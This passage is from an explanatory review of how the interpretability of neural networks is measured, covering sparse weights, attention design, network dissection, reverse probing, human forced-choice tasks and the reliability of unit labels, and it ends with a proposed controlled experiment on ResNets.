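They also trained a dense block of 1,024 units to imitate one layer's 8,192 sparse units. The block copied the layer's outputs closely, but each dense unit mixed contributions from roughly 150 sparse ones. One unit combined features for body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. This is direct evidence that compressing a layer can make its units ambiguous while barely changing what the layer computes.

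All of this evidence comes from five-layer models with an internal vector of 256 numbers, trained on very simple stories. Korznikov and colleagues note that models this small can't represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world. The models' units mostly respond to things like planning verbs, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story, and such things may be unusually easy to describe.

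### Sparse weights and the size of circuits

A circuit is the set of parts in a model that carries out a particular task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make circuits smaller by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each unit has few connections.

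Researchers trained sparse and dense language models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was frozen at its average activation. They measured each circuit's size by counting its connections. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

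Gao and colleagues found that, in models of a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger model had smaller circuits at the same loss, or a lower loss with circuits of the same size. Enlarging a model without adding nonzero weights improved both capability and interpretability.

A simple example shows why this could happen. If 100 units feed into another 100 through 1,000 of the 10,000 possible connections, each receiving unit has 10 inputs on average. With 1,000 units on each side and still only 1,000 connections in use, the average falls to one input, and training has many more ways to arrange the connections. The larger models in this experiment were wider but had the same number of layers, so the result suggests that scale helps interpretability but doesn't support the claim about depth.

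A small circuit may still be hard to understand, so the researchers analyzed three by hand, spending about a day on each. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that very long lists would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar capability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a low number of connections, but the researchers chose these three circuits because they looked simple.

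*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) analyzes single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same capability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable language models.

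### Attention design and parameter count

Circuits also differ between ordinary dense models. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), a study listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, compared three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models. Both families are transformers, in which components called attention heads move information between words. Each head in Pythia has its own set of values to pass on, while groups of six or seven heads in Qwen2.5 share one set, a design called grouped query attention.

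The study used three tasks: working out who received something in a sentence with two names, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, and recalling facts. For each task, Venkatesh disabled attention heads one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss hurt performance most, until performance had dropped by 80%. A low number of disabled heads means the task depends on few heads.

| Model | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts known to the whole family |
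|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | cannot do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(For facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper also gives a count of eight.)

The counts differ much more between families than between small and large models of the same family, and they do not rise steadily with size. Venkatesh concludes that attention design predicts the concentration of circuits better than parameter count does. This is true of these six models, but it is less certain that attention design is the cause, because the families also differ in training data, tokenizer, and training recipe. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect would require matched models trained with and without shared values.

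Part of the gap may come from the counting method, because disabling one shared set of values in Qwen2.5 affects every head in its group. If each of the six steps for repeated sequences disables a different group, Qwen2.5-1.5B loses 36 heads and Qwen2.5-7B loses 42, compared with 22 and 28 for the Pythia models of similar size. The gap for facts is too large to explain this way, but it depends on which facts are used. The count for Pythia-6.9B falls from 93 steps to 4 when the set includes all the facts it answers correctly.

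In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts is in the first layer. Everything later in the model may rely on this head, in which case disabling it would ruin performance on almost any task. Venkatesh checked that disabling other heads doesn't do this, but it would be more informative to test whether the model can still handle unrelated text with the first-layer head disabled. A head that every task depends on is easy to find, but finding it explains little about how the model recalls a fact.

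### Equal behaviour and the choice of tool

Interpretability can also mean how easily an investigator can discover something hidden in a model. For *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues trained 61 versions of two small language models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often. This controls for behaviour much as Korznikov and colleagues controlled for loss.

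The versions still differed widely. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. An automated investigator using it identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned the quirk by imitating a directly trained one. The training method that gave the most interpretable models depended on the quirk, the base model and the tool. These models have about a billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

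The tool also affects which layers a researcher can read. The logit lens translates a layer's representation directly into the words it makes most likely. The Jacobian lens, a newer variant, corrects for changes in the representation between layers. It works better than the logit lens in early layers and is equivalent to it in the last. Szablewski and colleagues therefore tried each tool at two or three layers and reported its best result. An early layer that looks unreadable through the logit lens may be readable with another tool. The decline across GPT-2's layers may likewise be due partly to the use of short descriptions of single units.

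## Why the measures disagree

The choice of tool affects the results for image classifiers as much as for language models. The table compares six measures, and its last two columns show how each score changes with network depth and with accuracy.

| Measure | What it tests | Basis | Concept list | Deeper networks | More accurate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique detectors | How many listed concepts match at least one unit | Single units | Broden | Higher, but also wider | Higher across architectures, mixed within one |
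| Detector ratio | The same number divided by the number of units | Single units | Broden | No clear trend | No clear trend |
| Reverse-probing score | Whether concept labels predict how a layer groups images | Whole representation | About 2,300 labels, including ImageNet's | Not tested | Higher overall, but not among the best networks |
| Forced-choice accuracy | Whether people can tell which image activates a unit | Single units | None | No clear difference | No clear difference |
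| Machine score | Whether a program can do the same | Single units | None | Not tested | Lower |
| Pointing and naming | Whether people can locate and describe a feature | Sparse autoencoder features | None | Not tested | No significant relation, though the estimates are negative |

The measures disagree partly because each study tested different networks, but they also disagree about the same designs. ResNet-152 has more unique detectors than VGG-16 but a lower detector ratio. VGG-16's machine score is slightly higher than ResNet-50's (89.3% versus 87.4%).

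### Rotation and the reverse-probing score

Bau and colleagues destroyed most of an AlexNet layer's concept detectors by rotating the layer's representation. The same rotation would not change the layer's reverse-probing score, because Laina and colleagues group images by the distances between their vectors, and rotation preserves distances.

To prove this, let u and v be the vectors of two images and Q an orthogonal matrix, so that QᵀQ = I. The squared distance between the rotated vectors is

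‖Qu − Qv‖² = (u − v)ᵀQᵀQ(u − v) = (u − v)ᵀ(u − v) = ‖u − v‖².

K-means groups vectors to minimize the total squared distance between each vector and its group's average. Rotating the vectors rotates these averages with them, so the distances stay the same, and so does the total for every possible grouping. If the algorithm starts from the same images, it forms the same groups at every step. The images keep their concept labels, so the entropy of the groups, the cross-entropy of the linear model and the score also stay the same.

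In the earlier example with a dog unit and a rug unit, a 45-degree rotation changed one photograph's outputs from (6, 4) to about (7.07, −1.41). The same rotation changes the outputs for a photograph of the rug alone from (0, 4) to about (2.83, 2.83). The outputs for the two photographs are 6 apart both before and after the rotation, but neither new unit is a dog unit or a rug unit.

Conversely, multiplying one unit's outputs by 100 doesn't change its network dissection label, but it probably changes the groups that K-means forms. Network dissection sets each unit's threshold from that unit's own activations, so the threshold also rises by a factor of 100 and the same regions stay active. But the distances between images, which K-means uses to form groups, now depend almost entirely on that one unit. Each method's result can therefore change while the other's stays the same, so the two methods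 can't be measuring the same property.

The forced-choice task and the machine score also depend on single units, since a rotation changes which images activate each unit most. A rotation should hardly affect pointing and naming, because a sparse autoencoder can undo it in its own weights and learn the same features. This may be why vision transformers did well in reverse probing but poorly on the machine score. A transformer could group images in ways that people have words for while mixing several concepts in each unit.

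### Units or learned features

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the choice of basis changes which network looks more interpretable. The study compared 80 units from VGG-16 with 80 from ResNet-50, which is deeper and slightly more accurate on ImageNet (76% against 72%).

For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorization to look for ten directions that together reproduced the whole layer's activations on those images. This method only allows directions and amounts that are zero or positive, which suits layers whose outputs are never negative. They kept the direction that was strongest in the most images. If a unit responded to both ears and headlights, this direction would ideally capture only one of them.

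Participants then did the forced-choice task for either the units or the directions. To make it harder to answer by elimination, Colin and colleagues chose weakly activating examples from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories. They inspected the trials and judged that this only partly worked.

| Network | Single units | Learned directions | Gain |
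|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |

The networks are practically tied on single units, but ResNet-50 leads by 3.6 points on learned directions (p = 0.016, apparently from a one-sided test). Colin and colleagues attribute this lead to greater superposition in ResNet-50. They measured how concentrated each direction's weights are on a few units, using the same formula as for heatmap locality, where 1 means all the weight is on a single unit. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16, so ResNet-50 spreads its directions over more units. This is indirect evidence of superposition, since a layer can spread a feature over many units without storing more features than it has units.

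ResNet-50's lead is also less certain than the p-value suggests. The test accounts for variation between participants, but another 80 units might give a different result. If units vary as much as they did in the pilot for the nine-network study, the margin of error for a comparison between networks is about 4.6 points. There is stronger evidence that learned directions are easier to understand than units, because the difference appears in both networks and each direction comes from the same layer and images as the unit it is compared with.

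The basis also affected the results for layer position. With learned directions, people did better on layers farther from the input in both networks (correlations of 0.35 and 0.38). With units, the correlations were only 0.09 for ResNet-50 and 0.24 for VGG-16, and neither was significant after correcting for multiple tests.

One objection to learned directions is that a network might not use them. Colin and colleagues checked how strongly the network's answer depended on each direction and on the matching unit. The directions were about as important as the units in ResNet-50 and slightly more important in VGG-16. A more serious objection is that the result depends on the researcher's choices, such as the method and the number of directions. Two researchers who train dictionaries on the same network may end up studying different directions, a problem that does not arise with units.

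Which basis to use depends on the question. A researcher who plans to inspect or remove units needs to know how interpretable the units are, and an easily understood dictionary doesn't help if the units are ambiguous. For a claim about what deep networks represent, unit scores alone are misleading if deeper networks have more superposition. In that case it's better to report both unit and dictionary scores, since a gap between them is also informative.

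### Concepts too large or too small to match

In network dissection, a concept can be too common for any unit to match. Each unit is active at only 0.5% of locations. Suppose a concept covers a larger fraction p of the same locations. The two regions can share at most 0.005 of the total, and together they cover at least p, so

IoU ≤ 0.005/p.

The IoU can exceed the cut-off of 0.04 only if p is below 0.005/0.04 = 0.125. A concept that covers more than an eighth of all locations therefore cannot have a detector, even if a unit is active only where the concept appears. If p is smaller than 0.005, the IoU is at most p/0.005, so the concept must cover more than 0.02% of locations to have a detector.

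| Share of locations covered by the concept | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 |
| 0.02% | 0.04 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.10 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 |
| 25% | 0.02 |

These limits assume that a unit's active locations are spread evenly across the subsets of images. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold using all of Broden but calculate the IoU only on images with labels from the concept's category. If a unit is active mostly within that subset, it marks more than 0.5% of the subset's locations and the upper limit rises. Textures are an extreme case because Broden has only 47 of them with about 140 images each, or roughly a tenth of the collection. A unit active only in those images would mark about 5% of their locations, so its IoU with a texture that filled all of them could be at most 0.05. Enlarging the activation maps can also change the marked share a little.

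For colours the assumption holds almost exactly, because almost every image has colour labels. Each pixel gets one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of pixels, and the highest possible IoU for such a colour is 0.055. A colour that covered 15% could never have a detector, so a unit that responded perfectly to grey could count as uninterpretable if grey is common enough. Colour units are most common near the input, so the limit may exaggerate the advantage of later layers.

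The resolution of the activation maps could also favour some architectures. For a standard 224-pixel image, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 14-by-14 maps, while those of GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and DenseNet have 7-by-7 maps. An object that fills exactly one cell of the finer grid covers only a quarter of a cell in the coarser one. If we ignore the smoothing from enlargement, a VGG-16 unit could match this object with an IoU of 1, but a ResNet unit could reach only 0.25. That is still far above the 0.04 threshold, but it leaves less room for other errors.

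Map resolution can't explain why ResNet has more unique detectors than VGG-16, since ResNet's coarser maps should lower its count. It might help explain why GoogLeNet has fewer than VGG-16 when both are trained on Places. GoogLeNet's best units for several displayed objects were in an earlier block, where its maps are still 14 by 14. Shrinking VGG-16's maps to 7 by 7 before scoring them would be an easy test of this.

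### Which concepts are on the list

As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, a unit scores badly if Broden lacks its concept, so the count of unique detectors is a lower bound on the number of recognisable concepts in a layer. The shortfall can differ between networks, which may partly explain why those trained on Places have higher counts.

Methods that label units with CLIP allow a much longer list of concepts. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), for example, can use concepts from any text and doesn't need labelled images. But the results depend on what CLIP can recognise, which may again favour some networks over others.

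A concept list that is too close to the training labels causes a different problem. A classifier's output units are trained to respond to its classes, so if the list consists of those same classes, a more accurate network will have better-matched output units almost by definition. Reverse probing has a milder version of this problem when it uses ImageNet labels to help explain groups of ImageNet photographs.

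The forced-choice task doesn't use concept lists. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) defends this approach by arguing that nobody can give necessary and sufficient conditions for many everyday categories, so the practical test of interpretability is human judgment. But a correct choice doesn't show whether the unit responds, for example, to dogs or to animals in general.

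### The reliability of unit labels

Counting detectors also assumes that the labels would be similar with other images. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) tested this by running network dissection on one network with two labelled datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 units that were strongly activated with either dataset, 69 (56%) got very different labels. Few of these changes can be explained by units responding to several things and each dataset revealing one of them, because only 7 of the 69 had an IoU above 0.04 for both labels.

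Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse a simpler source of error, chance variation in the sample of test images. They describe labelling a unit as machine learning in reverse, because it searches for a human concept that fits the unit rather than a network that fits human labels. Labelling can overfit just as training can. With hundreds of concepts to choose from, one may fit a unit well only on the images tested.

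They prove a limit on this error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated IoU of every concept on a list of C concepts is within

r = √(ln(2C/δ) / 2m)

of its true value, where m is the number of images in which the unit is active or the concept is present. The true IoU of the chosen label is then at most 2r below that of the best concept on the list. For a list as long as Broden's 1,197 concepts, with δ = 0.05 and m = 1,000, r is about 0.073, which is larger than the whole cut-off of 0.04. Reducing r to 0.02 would take about 13,500 such images.

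This is a worst-case guarantee, and typical errors are much smaller. With 1,000 relevant images and a true IoU of 0.04, the standard error for a single concept is about 0.006. The formula treats each image as one observation, but Broden's labels apply to pixels, which are not independent within a photograph. It also assumes that the images are a random sample of those the researcher cares about, so it doesn't cover a switch from ADE20k to Pascal.

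Yan and colleagues propose testing how stable a unit's label is by resampling the images many times and labelling the unit on each sample. The resulting set of candidate concepts has a guaranteed probability of containing the right one. Doing the same for a whole layer would show how much its number of unique detectors depends on the images.

A score can be stable and still useless. In one of the paper's simulations, a unit is active on 5% of images and the concept is present in 0.1%. Of the measures compared, the fastest to stabilize is accuracy, the share of images on which the unit and concept agree. The simulation's probabilities give an accuracy of 95.08%, but a concept that never appeared would score 95.00%, because the unit is inactive on 95% of images.

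*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* checks for this kind of failure in 18 ways of scoring a label. One test randomly deletes half of a correct concept's labels, imitating a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. The other adds wrong labels until there are twice as many, imitating a description that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five passed both tests: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve.

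Most failures involved rare concepts. Suppose a unit perfectly matches a concept found in 100 of 100,000 images, and we then wrongly add the concept's label to 100 other images. The IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. When activations and labels are both yes or no, the AUC, another common score, is the average of the share of active images with the label and the share of inactive images without it. It falls only to 0.9995.

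These results support the use of IoU in network dissection, but they weaken some of the other evidence:

- In the 2017 rater check, people saw only a unit's most active images. This measures what share of those images fit the label, and the added labels never lowered that score. Raters would accept "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs.
- *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* classes the forced-choice task as close to the AUC. Someone who wrongly thinks that a dog unit responds to all animals would still choose a dog over a landscape.
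- OpenAI's scores for GPT-2 came partly from a mixture of strongly activating and random passages. With that kind of mixture, correlation fell for only about 60% of units when the test added wrong labels, so descriptions that are too broad may get high scores.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. The researchers also took units whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and checked whether the correct label outscored the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81, and the score based only on the images that most activate a unit 0.67. IoU probably loses some information because it treats a unit as either active or inactive.

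*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured this correlation by asking human raters whether a described concept was present in each image. Checking one description against a whole dataset would cost about $600. Raters were also wrong 13% of the time, so if a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 images, one rater would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 1,300 others.

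Oikarinen and colleagues mostly showed raters images that activated the unit and that an image-text model scored as likely to contain the concept, then reweighted the answers to correct for this selection. This cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 30. Combining several ratings according to how often raters make mistakes cut the cost by another factor of 5. Together, the two changes reduced the estimated cost of the whole study from $108,000 to $720.

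Across two vision models, the best descriptions of units overall were weighted sums of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. This fits the evidence that many units respond to several things, which a count of single labels doesn't capture. The study compared ways of describing units, but the sampling method requires few enough resources to compare networks too.

### A decisive comparison

Researchers would have to vary depth, width, accuracy and training objective independently to separate their effects. The table gives one possible design, which extends the ResNet comparison suggested earlier. Map resolution is the same at all three depths, so it would not confound the comparison.

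| Property | Settings |
|---|---|
| Depth | 50, 101 or 152 layers |
| Width | Half, standard or double |
| Training objective | Category labels or a self-supervised task |
| Amount of training data | A quarter, half or all of the images |
| Random start | Three for each combination |

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 162 networks, all trained for the same number of steps. Varying the amount of data is meant to change accuracy, so that researchers could compare, for instance, a 50-layer network trained on all the images with a 152-layer network that reaches the same accuracy with half of them. For both objectives, accuracy would mean the accuracy of a linear probe on the frozen representation.

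The analysis should estimate the effect of depth both with and without adjusting for accuracy. The unadjusted estimate shows whether making a network deeper changes its interpretability overall, including through accuracy. The adjusted estimate shows whether depth makes a difference among equally accurate networks. Using less training data could affect interpretability other than through accuracy, for example by encouraging memorisation. A smaller experiment should therefore vary accuracy another way, such as by changing the strength of image distortions during training, and check that the relation between accuracy and interpretability is similar.

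With 54 networks at each depth, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two depths of roughly half the standard deviation that remains among networks after accounting for the other properties (2.8 × √(2/54) ≈ 0.54).

The scoring needs as much care as the training:

- Count detectors among the same number of randomly chosen units in every layer, such as 512, so that wide layers don't get more chances.
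- Use images and concepts unrelated to the training classes, and repeat the labelling with a second dataset.
- Score several layers at matching relative positions, as well as the last one.
- Measure the forced-choice baseline of every network with uninformative examples.
- Score both single units and the features of equally large dictionaries, and have people check a random sample of each.

If the units of deeper networks scored lower but their dictionary features did not, depth would be spreading concepts over more units without making the features harder to recognise. If both scored higher at equal width and accuracy, the 2017 claim about depth would hold for ResNets. Testing the claim for vision transformers would require a second set of networks, because transformer units behave differently on several of these measures.
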